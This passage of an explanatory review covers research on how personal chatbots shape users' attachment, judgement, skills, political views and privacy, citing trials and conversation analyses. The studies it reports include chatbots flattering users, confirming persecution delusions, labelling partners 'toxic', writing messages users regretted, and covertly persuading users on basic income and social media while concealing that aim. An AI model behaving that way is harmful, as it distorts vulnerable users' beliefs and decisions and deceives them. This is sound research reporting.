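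| Personal disclosures counted in transcripts | Rose faster with memory; average 3.34 against 3.04, narrowly short of significance | Exploratory |
| Impossible suggestions accepted from the AI | No detectable difference | Preregistered |
| Plausible suggestions accepted from the AI | 0.48 more with memory | Exploratory |
| Comfort asking experts for advice | 0.30 points higher with the profile | Preregistered outcome, altered analysis |
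| Comfort asking friends for advice | 0.25 points higher with the profile, not significant | Preregistered outcome, altered analysis |
| Willingness to take the chatbot's advice, first day | 0.34 points lower with memory, 0.39 lower with the profile | Exploratory |

The results on disclosure suggest that people may tell a chatbot more when it has memory, without noticing. If Ana's chatbot remembers the quarrel, she can skip the background and add new details, and the conversation may feel no more intimate than the last. The results on suggestions come from a task about unusual uses for a household object. People whose chatbot had memory accepted more of the workable ideas but no more of the unworkable ones, so these results are not evidence of blind trust.

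After five days of asking AI for advice, people whose chatbot had no personalisation or remembered earlier conversations were less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those whose chatbot used a profile from a questionnaire did not show the same decline. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot using a profile seems like a machine, while one that remembers earlier conversations seems more like a person and can more easily take a person's place. The trial did not test this explanation. It also had no group without AI, so the decline may have had another cause.

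The first-day result is odd because the chatbot in the memory group had nothing to remember yet. It differed from the unpersonalised one only in being instructed to tailor its replies, and that instruction alone may have made people warier of its advice. Jain and colleagues suspected that a similar instruction affected their tests of sycophancy.

### Why memory seems to do so little

Companies promote memory as a way to make chatbots more useful. The trials so far give little support to the assumption, often made by critics, that memory also gives chatbots a stronger hold on people. Other features had clearer effects, including in a trial where the chatbot remembered nothing.

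| | Kirk and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues | Akbulut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four weeks, 20 conversations | Three weeks, 12 conversations | Five days, 5 conversations |
| Topics | Chosen from a menu of 25 | Chosen from a list of 16 | Assigned each day |
| Memory | Half of participants | None | One group of three |
| Clearest influences | Warmth, personal topics | Sycophancy | Repeated exposure |

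The trials may have been too short. On the last of five days, a chatbot can draw on only four earlier conversations. The DeepMind team also designed its trial to detect differences of 0.30 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed effects as small as those of sycophancy. These points apply less to the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which about 1,000 people used a chatbot with memory and 1,000 used one without for four weeks. People's view of the chatbot as a friend or a tool settled within the first week and then stayed much the same, so there was no sign that the effect of memory was only beginning, although the results could still be different after three months.

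The personalisation may have been too weak, though participants in both trials clearly noticed it. The DeepMind chatbot used only what people had stated and had instructions not to speculate further, so the trial provides little evidence about a system that infers that Ana turns bitter whenever the pastor comes up.

Assigned topics are a more convincing explanation. Memory matters most when a person returns to the same question, and the DeepMind trial assigned a different topic each day, such as the foundations of a healthy relationship or how to plan a difficult conversation. Kirk and colleagues let people choose topics from a menu, but people didn't have to continue an earlier conversation. Ana keeps returning to one decision over three months, so her chatbot can connect today's doubt with what she said in the first week.

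Feeling known may also depend less on memory than people assume. In the larger trial, among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those who used a relationship-seeking version rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those who used a relationship-avoiding one. In the study of sycophancy, people felt increasingly understood over three weeks by a chatbot that kept no memory of earlier conversations. They remembered those conversations themselves and may have credited the chatbot with a familiarity it didn't have.

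For attachment, this last explanation has the most support. Warmth, agreement and personal topics all affected how people felt about the chatbot or how much they relied on it, and memory added little. For belief, the question is still open, because these trials mostly measured feelings, habits and attitudes to AI. In many of the benchmark tests, memory made models agree with users more, and that shows up in what a reply says or leaves out. Ana felt no closer to her chatbot when it didn't mention the hardship fund, but the omission could still have affected where her money went.

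No trial has yet varied memory and sycophancy independently and then measured what people believe. Kirk and colleagues have some relevant data, which they are reporting separately. Every week, their participants also discussed with the chatbot a moral dilemma and whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity, and the chatbot had memory for half of the participants.

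## How often do people hand their judgement to a chatbot in ordinary use?

In a trial, researchers choose the chatbot and usually the topics, so the results can't show how often people let a chatbot judge or decide for them in everyday life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk.

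### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort:

- **Beliefs**, by convincing them that the land is degraded scrub when it is a forest with endangered species.
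- **Value judgements**, if they know the facts but the conversation presses them, without their noticing, to put economic needs above the nature they care about.
- **Actions**, if they know the facts and value the forest but are short of time, and submit a public comment written by the chatbot that misstates their position.

Two of these criteria depend on the person's own values, as philosophical accounts of autonomy do, and a transcript rarely reveals those values. The researchers therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts beliefs, value judgements or actions. They compare this to a doctor's control over a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control creates potential for harm, but the patient is disempowered only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their own interests. Similarly,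 a user who asks Claude for a moral verdict creates disempowerment potential, but is not disempowered by this definition if the verdict fits their own values.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as coding help, leaving 110,233 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in these conversations, from "none" to "severe". For example, confirming a user's delusion counted as severe potential for distorting beliefs. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

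The table applies Claude's rates to 100 million conversations a day, the volume that Sharma and colleagues assume for a large chatbot. The rates for value judgements and actions at the severe level come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Finding | Share of conversations | Number per day |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential, beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Severe potential, value judgements | about 1 in 2,100 | about 48,000 |
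| Severe potential, actions | about 1 in 6,000 | about 17,000 |
| Signs of actual distortion, beliefs | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs of actual distortion, actions | 0.018% | 18,000 |

These figures count conversations, not people, and one person in a crisis could account for dozens. The rates also differ widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 5% of conversations about health and under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of the total. For relationships and lifestyle, the paper gives 8% and Anthropic's summary gives about 9.5%.

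### Persecution stories, verdicts and scripts

To protect privacy, an AI model grouped similar conversations and summarised them, using illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations. In one group of severe cases, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Claude treated ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof, with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Across all conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common cause was Claude agreeing with what the user already thought. Claude rarely made things up outright. Most of these conversations escalated, much as the model of delusional spirals predicts.

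When Claude distorted users' value judgements, it was usually judging other people based only on the user's account. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Users asked questions such as "am I wrong?" and rarely disputed the answer.

In cases involving actions, Claude typically wrote a complete script, such as romantic messages, including the emojis, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users appeared to send these messages word for word, then came back for more. Some expressed regret, saying "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who had adopted false beliefs rarely expressed regret, even after ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators.

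Anthropic concludes that users voluntarily gave up their judgement and Claude went along, rather than that users were passively manipulated. This fairly describes who started the exchange, but it is less convincing about who was responsible, because the potential for distortion was greater when users showed signs of vulnerability, and Anthropic decides how to train Claude to respond when a vulnerable person asks what to do.

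### The rise over 2025 and users' approval

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, Sharma and colleagues tracked change using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

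The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase took several months, so the new models alone probably don't explain it. Personal topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the change in topics doesn't fully explain the increase either. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. The sample may also have changed. As models made fewer basic mistakes, users may have had fewer to report, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of those rated.

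Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than average, and this held for each of the three kinds. This fits trials in which people preferred sycophantic chatbots. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs. A company that relies on ratings could therefore learn about a message that a user regretted sending, but not about a false belief that a user still holds.

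The team also tested whether a reward model, which scores replies during training, favours disempowering ones. They generated up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts and kept the highest-scoring reply to each. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The reward model neither reproduced the bias in users' ratings nor discouraged such replies.

### How reliable the rates are

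To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three kinds of distortion and four risk factors such as vulnerability and attachment. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is good enough to compare topics, but it leaves the rates for rare severe cases uncertain. The 0.076% rate represents about 1,140 conversations. If Opus had wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 conversations as severe, that would account for almost as many, and a check of 50 conversations cannot rule this out. The rates could also be too low, because the first filter removed about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential in a separate test.

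The data also come from one provider, and other chatbots have different users and behave differently. A Claude model rated other Claude models' conversations, so it may have missed problems that those models also miss.

For long relationships with a chatbot, the biggest limitation is that Opus rated each transcript separately. The chat in which Ana asked where to give £200 contains two sensible recommendations, so Opus would probably rate the potential as "none". The transcript would not show that the chatbot kept returning to her doubts over three months, or what she did next. If she sent the pastor a letter written by the chatbot and regretted it, she might tell her friend in the choir but not the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low, although rating errors could have made them too high.

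The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, also notes in its section on human autonomy that independent researchers have little access to real conversations, and that few studies last long enough to tell a temporary adjustment from a lasting change.

### Asking for a verdict or for help with thinking

A newer study, *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), analysed 140,834 messages that 52 US adults sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. A model sorted personal questions by whether the user wanted an answer or help in reaching one. The researchers say people use the chatbot as an oracle when they want it to give the answer, as in "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" Someone who asks what might make the criticism fair or unfair is still making the judgement themselves.

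In two public collections of chats, over 90% of questions about understanding people or judging right and wrong took the oracle form, compared with about half of questions about what to do or how to word a message.

Among the 52 adults, the odds that a personal question took the oracle form rose by 40% a year. Someone who began with half of their personal questions in that form would reach about 58% a year later. Oracle requests did not rise detectably as a share of all messages, partly because people less often asked the chatbot to write personal messages for them. But people sent twice as many messages each year as the year before, so the number of oracle requests per person more than doubled annually.

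Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named the kind of personal request they made most often to the chatbot. After seeing the results, 19 said they wanted to ask for fewer verdicts. The study recruited people who regularly discussed personal matters with AI, and many eligible people dropped out, so its rates do not describe users in general.

The chatbot's manner also affects how often people hand over their judgement. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed messages from Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week sycophancy trial and found that oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the one that challenged users and 4.4% to the neutral one. Making a chatbot more argumentative may therefore not reduce how much people rely on its verdicts.

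Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured how Claude responds to such requests. In about 6% of conversations in March and April 2026, users asked what they should do in their personal lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Ana's question involves both. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems, and in a difficult test Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Other changes to the model may have contributed to the drop.

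People who ask for a verdict do not always act on it. Anthropic cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute in which people were very likely to follow AI guidance, even when the stakes were high. But in an experiment on charitable donations, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed what people did when real money was involved. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) describes people who consulted an AI fortune-teller before resigning from a job or continuing their studies. They said the consultation affected when they acted more than what they chose.

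### Does delegating thought weaken skill?

Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowerment if people need that skill to understand their situation or to judge and act by their own values. They do not count every lost skill, because a person with GPS, for example, can forget how to navigate by the stars and be no worse off.

The best evidence of an effect on skill comes from mathematics. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some people access to GPT-5 while they worked on fractions. In one experiment, 585 people did eleven problems with or without the AI, then three without it. The AI group solved 71% of the final three problems, compared with 77% in the control group. An earlier experiment found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its rules for excluding participants may have exaggerated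 the difference. The AI group also skipped more problems in both experiments, though the increase in the later one could be due to chance.

People's results seemed to depend on how they used the AI. Those who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between them, although their scores beforehand were similar. The most likely explanation is lack of practice, since people who asked for answers had worked through fewer problems themselves. A session of about 15 minutes is too short to show whether people lose a skill they already have.

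Longer studies are harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after they started using AI, though something else may have changed in that time. It also cites a study of 666 people in which heavier AI users rated their critical thinking lower, but people who think less critically may use AI more. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes an OECD review in which several studies found that people's work improved while they had AI, but that they did no better, and sometimes worse, once they lost access to it.

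Earlier tools give some reason for optimism. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (Fan and Liu, 2026) reports a survey of 915 Chinese students in the humanities and social sciences, in which 56% thought AI had improved their independent thinking and 26% thought it had harmed it. Self-reports are weak evidence here, since people who rely on a chatbot's judgement often don't realise how much they rely on it.

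It is unclear how far this applies to moral and personal judgement. Ana may also need practice at deciding whether the pastor was unfair, or how much her mother's feelings should count, but there is no answer key to test whether she is getting worse at it. If the results on hints carry over, she would do better to ask the chatbot what the pastor might say in his own defence than to ask it who was right.

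## Can a chatbot shift its users' political views without their noticing?

So far, nobody has wanted Ana's chatbot to push her in a particular direction. But a company could tell its chatbot to promote a policy or a candidate while helping users with something else. Doing this without telling users that the chatbot aims to persuade them is called stealth persuasion.

Chatbots can change people's political opinions considerably when people discuss politics with them. In a field experiment published in November 2026, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions only about a tenth as much as one open conversation.

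### One open conversation about politics

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on an issue before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them towards one side. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could stop after two turns and still be paid.

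Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, those who talked to GPT-4o moved 11.8 points on a 100-point scale towards the position the model argued for. GPT-4.5 moved people by 10.5 points and Grok-3 by 9.1. An older version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training, moved them by 8.6 points. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o is larger than the 1.6 points expected from training a model with ten times as much computing power. Conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

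Part of the change lasted. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether talking to a chatbot could shift people's political views during real election campaigns. Participants exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a model that argued for a leading candidate in the 2024 US, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election, or discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. The conversations shifted candidate preferences more than video adverts usually do, and about a third of the effect remained after more than a month. However, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia cautions that the effects might not appear in a real campaign.

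### Facts persuade more than tailoring

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the models different strategies. Supplying as many facts and as much evidence as possible worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Two techniques that depend on understanding the listener did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which puts a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences.

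Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. But the changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A user who feels well informed after such a conversation may have come to believe several false claims.

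Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and never more than one point. The models had each person's starting opinion and written reasons for it, and in some versions nine further details such as age and party. This counts against the fear that a chatbot can find a secret argument that works on one particular person. It is weaker evidence about months of conversation, which might increase persuasion by building trust or giving the chatbot many chances to return to a subject.

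### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested those possibilities in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by building their own chatbot service, with web search and voice features like those in commercial products. It ran on two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The team asked people who already used AI to bring a document describing their preferences, so that the new chatbot could personalise its replies from the start. Participants then spent four weeks getting used to it through tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

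The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota into three groups for eight weeks:

- **Stealth (1,422 people):** the chatbot argued against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.
- **Control (1,106 people):** the chatbot had no such instruction.
- **Single conversation (632 people):** the chatbot had no such instruction, but at the end these people had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a separate chatbot.

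In the stealth group, the chatbot was instructed to mention basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the user was already discussing a topic such as jobs, taxes or poverty. Someone who asked how automation might affect their work could get an ordinary answer that also explained why basic income would help, or why it would be a mistake. Another model checked each mention and removed closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

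The table compares each kind of persuasion with a group that did not receive it. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change in attitude, on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for paying $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |
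| Feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | +0.13 | +1.55 |
| Feeling that the chatbot was biased, in standard deviations | +0.12 | +1.28 |

The stealth effect on attitudes is only just distinguishable from zero. It was significant in the preregistered one-sided test, which tests only for movement in the predicted direction, but its two-sided interval reaches zero. Even the upper end of that interval is only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

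The comparison does favour the open conversation, because people answered the questions right after it, while those in the stealth group might have last seen an argument weeks earlier. The team cancelled a follow-up survey that would have shown how long each effect lasted. If the open conversation's effect faded as much over a month as effects did in the UK experiments, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain, still four times the stealth effect.

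### Few people received the argument

The stealth group averaged about 65 conversations each, and basic income came up in about two of them (3.4%). After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page. These changes raised the share to 60% by the end. The team estimates that reaching 60% without them would have taken another 11 weeks.

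An average over the whole group therefore includes many people who never received the treatment. It would be misleading simply to compare those who did receive it with the control group, because people who often discuss the economy may differ from people who don't. Velez and colleagues instead divided the effect on everyone by the increase in the share of people reached:

effect on people reached = effect on the whole group ÷ increase in the share reached

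People counted as reached if the chatbot had argued its assigned side to them at least once. This is stricter than counting any mention, since some mentions were hedged or neutral. Among people who completed the final survey, the instruction added 51 percentage points to the share reached. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.067; the published figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 0.068.

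The calculation assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who never received the assigned argument. If a hedged mention of the argument also influenced some people, 0.068 is too high for those who did receive it. Even at 0.068, people who received the argument moved only about a fifth as much as people in the open conversation, so the rarity of the argument explains only part of the gap.

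### Why the argument had so little effect

Sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The stealth messages were also weaker when the chatbot argued against the policy, because it often began by acknowledging the benefits. The effect was 0.057 standard deviations among people it tried to win over to basic income and 0.022 among those it tried to turn against the policy. The open conversation moved supporters more than opponents, so supporters were not simply harder to persuade.

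More frequent arguments did not produce a larger effect. The team replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings that person would give the chatbot to bring up basic income. The third of people with the most predicted openings later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. This is evidence against the idea that each additional mention persuades people a little more. However, it compares roughly two arguments with one, so we can't infer from it what effect 20 would have.

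The effect also did not clearly grow over time. In seven weekly surveys, the difference between the stealth group and the others stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 standard deviations, which is compatible with no effect. But the early surveys are a weak test of growth, because most of the stealth group had not yet encountered a mention.

The effect may also have worn off between mentions. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had discussed a suitable topic within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had done so within a week. People chose when to discuss such topics, so other differences between them could explain this pattern. If the effect fades within days, a chatbot would have to keep repeating its argument to maintain a small shift.

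### A hidden slant when people discuss the topic

A side experiment during the four introductory weeks suggests that hiding a chatbot's aim does not by itself make its persuasion weak. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half the participants, the chatbot argued that social media is good for mental health, steered web searches towards favourable sources and had instructions never to reveal its aim. For the other half, it gave a balanced account.

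The hidden slant moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the eight weeks on basic income. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later, then stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for several weeks. After nine weeks it had fallen to 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. One of the more durable changes was in a factual belief. For about eight weeks, people remained less likely to believe that scientists consider social media harmful.

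The team had not preregistered this test, and people may change their minds more easily on one of the two topics than on the other. The test still separates the effect of a hidden purpose from the effect of how much the conversation covers the slanted subject, which the main experiment combined. The chatbot hid its purpose in both experiments, but in the side experiment the whole conversation was about that subject. Users who bring up a topic themselves give a chatbot the same opportunity to slant a whole conversation about it.

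### What users noticed

In the stealth group, ratings of whether the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade rose by about 0.12 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale. This small rise suggests that most people noticed little, though four in ten had seen no mention of basic income. The group trusted the chatbot as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages.

However, they were less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations in each case. Velez and colleagues argue that stealth persuasion therefore has a commercial cost. Nobody has yet shown that customers would leave, and the evidence here is thin because the differences were barely statistically significant and the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week.

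A company that wanted its chatbot to campaign more forcefully would probably be working against the part of its training that rewards replies people like. The team generated openly persuasive replies to messages that had received stealthy ones, and scored both with a reward model. The stealthy replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher.

### How far the result applies

Velez and colleagues designed their study to give stealth persuasion a good chance of working. They chose basic income because few people have firm views on it and because it relates to everyday worries about work and money. They selected models that were good at finding openings, and tested the persuasion instruction on participants' real conversations before using it. A separate test showed that both models could change people's minds about basic income, by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a single conversation. The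 same method would probably achieve even less on abortion or immigration, where people's views are firmer and the topic comes up less often.

However, the instruction was deliberately restrained. A company willing to risk discovery could allow more than two sentences, or train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it. Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models this way. At each turn, their system generated at least 12 candidate replies and chose the one most likely to change the person's mind, which added 2.3 points to the effect. Nobody has tested whether such training would help when the subject must seem to come up by chance.

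The participants were also more politically engaged than voters in general. The researchers invited almost five million voters, and 4,423 enrolled. The consent form told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, which could have put them on guard. But they were also paid for regular use, which gave the chatbot more opportunities to persuade some of them than it would otherwise have had.

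The most important uncertainty about long relationships with a chatbot is how trust changes its influence. The stealth effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the service beforehand and 0.021 among those who did not. This difference could easily be due to chance, but its direction is consistent with familiarity making people easier to influence. Participants also had only four weeks with the chatbot, much less than many users have had with their usual one.

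The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding a hidden instruction to an ordinary chatbot will not quickly change many minds on a single policy. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that small effects can still matter in a close election, but their estimate of one percentage point is too uncertain to show that this method would change the result.

### One policy and a general outlook

Stealth persuasion reached so few people mainly because basic income seldom fits into a conversation. Users would encounter a slant in general outlook much more often, because it could shape answers on many subjects without naming a policy. For example, a chatbot could consistently mention the drawbacks of regulation before its benefits, or treat tradition as something that needs justifying, in answers about schools, housing, medicine and history.

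The experiment did not test this kind of influence. Velez and colleagues point out that a broad slant would affect replies on many topics, giving outside auditors more chances to detect it. This is a safeguard against a slant that is the same for everyone, but it would work less well if the slant depended on each user's history, because an auditor with a new account would not receive the replies a long-standing user gets.

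The experiment also tested only arguments against what people already believed. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users would instead push them towards views they already hold. Rafael Batista, co-author of the earlier experiment on number rules, warned in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that a chatbot might select material that favours a voter's existing leaning. In the political trials described earlier, however, only chatbots instructed to validate people made attitudes more extreme.

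Ana's situation resembles the side experiment on social media more than the one on basic income. She brings up her church almost every week, so a chatbot with a hidden aim would have regular opportunities to pursue it. Her political views could also change without any conversation about politics. For example, if she opposes assisted dying because her church does, she may reconsider after losing her faith, and a search of her transcripts for political persuasion would find nothing.

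### How often people bring up politics

A chatbot's opportunities for political persuasion depend on what people choose to discuss with it. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 US conversations with Claude from one week in late September 2026. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives figures for Election Day but no rate for voting recommendations.

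| Share of US Claude conversations | Late September | Election Day |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% | about 10% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | more than 5% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | not given |

In a sample of that size, 0.01% is about 25 conversations. On the researchers' own service, a similar share of conversations during the experiment, 0.74%, concerned the midterms. The earlier figures in Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* were under 0.5% for most of the year and just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. Those figures covered business products as well as the consumer app, so they cannot be used to measure how much election use has grown.

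Political conversations can be a small share of all chatbot conversations and still involve a much larger share of users. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports a survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October. Someone who talks to a chatbot 200 times and asks about the election once would count towards the 8%, even though only 0.5% of their conversations were about the election. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* points out that half a percent of an enormous number of conversations is still a large number, and that people may remember these conversations better than most others.

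Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults in April 2026. It found that 63% were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help decide their vote in the midterms, and 56% said they never used chatbots to learn about politics.

Some voters ask chatbots how to vote, or come close. NPR describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican but avoids candidates from the Make America Great Again movement, and asked it to compare the candidates on issues he cared about. ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could help him apply his own criteria. Johnson considered it a "people pleaser" and took that into account.

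The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Claude advised a voter to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) found that chatbots recommended candidates and got facts about voting wrong. Even when a voter asks for such advice and the chatbot gives it openly, the voter cannot easily see why it recommended one candidate over another.

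Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics with a chatbot to be hard to influence, because they tend to be politically engaged and have firm views. That is plausible for a presidential race, but even an engaged voter may know nothing about two candidates for a county court, and has few other sources to check a chatbot's answer against. Anthropic found that during the midterms, people were much more likely to ask Claude to weigh the options or choose for them in judicial races and on ballot measures. A slanted chatbot would probably have more influence there than through even a large number of passing remarks about basic income.

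## Does talking to a personal AI make people speak more freely or less?

Chatbots make it easier to say things people are afraid to tell others. In her first week with a chatbot, Ana typed that she was no longer sure she believed any of what her church taught, which she had not dared to tell anyone there. But chatbots also keep a record, suggest wording and opinions, and sometimes decline to help. Whether people end up speaking more freely depends partly on whether they go on to talk to someone else.

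### Saying things for the first time

Of the 24 regular users in the study by Volpato and colleagues, 17 said they confided in chatbots partly because they felt safe from judgement and from having their secrets passed on. One said a chatbot "can't form opinions about you". Some found it a relief just to type their feelings out. However, 13 had faced stigma or conflict over using AI for emotional support, which can lead people to hide that they confide in a chatbot.

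Chatbots can also help people who know what they think but struggle to express it. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites speech-to-text tools for people with disabilities and assistance with language, style and technical knowledge. In October 2025, the free-expression rapporteurs of the United Nations and three regional organisations adopted a similar text, the OSCE's *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*, which adds that AI can help minorities and people with dissenting views reach an audience. Speakers of less common languages benefit less, because English dominates the training data.

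Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes an interest in expressing oneself from an interest in communicating, which requires other people to hear and understand. Brown argues that most of the value of free speech comes from communication, since few people want to speak alone in a forest. A chatbot's reply can feel like being heard, but no other person has learned anything. Ana gains a freedom she lacked if she uses the chatbot to rehearse what she will tell her mother. But if she feels she has talked about it enough, as people did after one sycophantic conversation in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, she may never tell her mother.

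### Who can read the conversations

A conversation with a chatbot leaves a written record on a company's servers. Staff may review it, a court can order the company to keep it or hand it over, police can seek it with a warrant, and anyone who gets into the account can read it. People who know this may avoid saying lawful things for fear of the consequences, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

Courts have already used these powers. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the *New York Times* copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including ones that users had deleted. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. In November, the judge ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Taking out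 names helps, but someone from Ana's choir might still recognise her from the quarrel with the pastor.

Users have also exposed conversations by accident. In the summer of 2025, thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations turned up in Google searches because users had ticked a box that made them discoverable. OpenAI then removed the option.

People are most afraid to disclose information that could lead to prosecution. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, aiming for equal numbers from states that ban abortion and states that allow it. Many participants had disclosed sensitive details, and most accepted the privacy risks because the answers were useful. Abortion was the main exception, and some were also wary of discussing sexually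 transmitted infections, sexual orientation or gender identity.

Participants considered chatbots riskier for privacy than search engines, period-tracking apps or healthcare providers. Few did more to protect themselves than delete data or share less. Sharing less is a form of self-censorship, but the study can't show how common it is, because the researchers deliberately chose some participants with high concern about privacy and some with low. Everyone had also used a chatbot for this purpose, so the sample leaves out anyone too worried to ask at all.

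Other people may speak freely because they misunderstand the risk. Many participants were unsure or wrong about what companies do with their data. Kaleva and colleagues also cite interviews with 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support, many of whom wrongly assumed that the US law protecting medical records applied to their chats. Such people could later regret what they said if the record came out.

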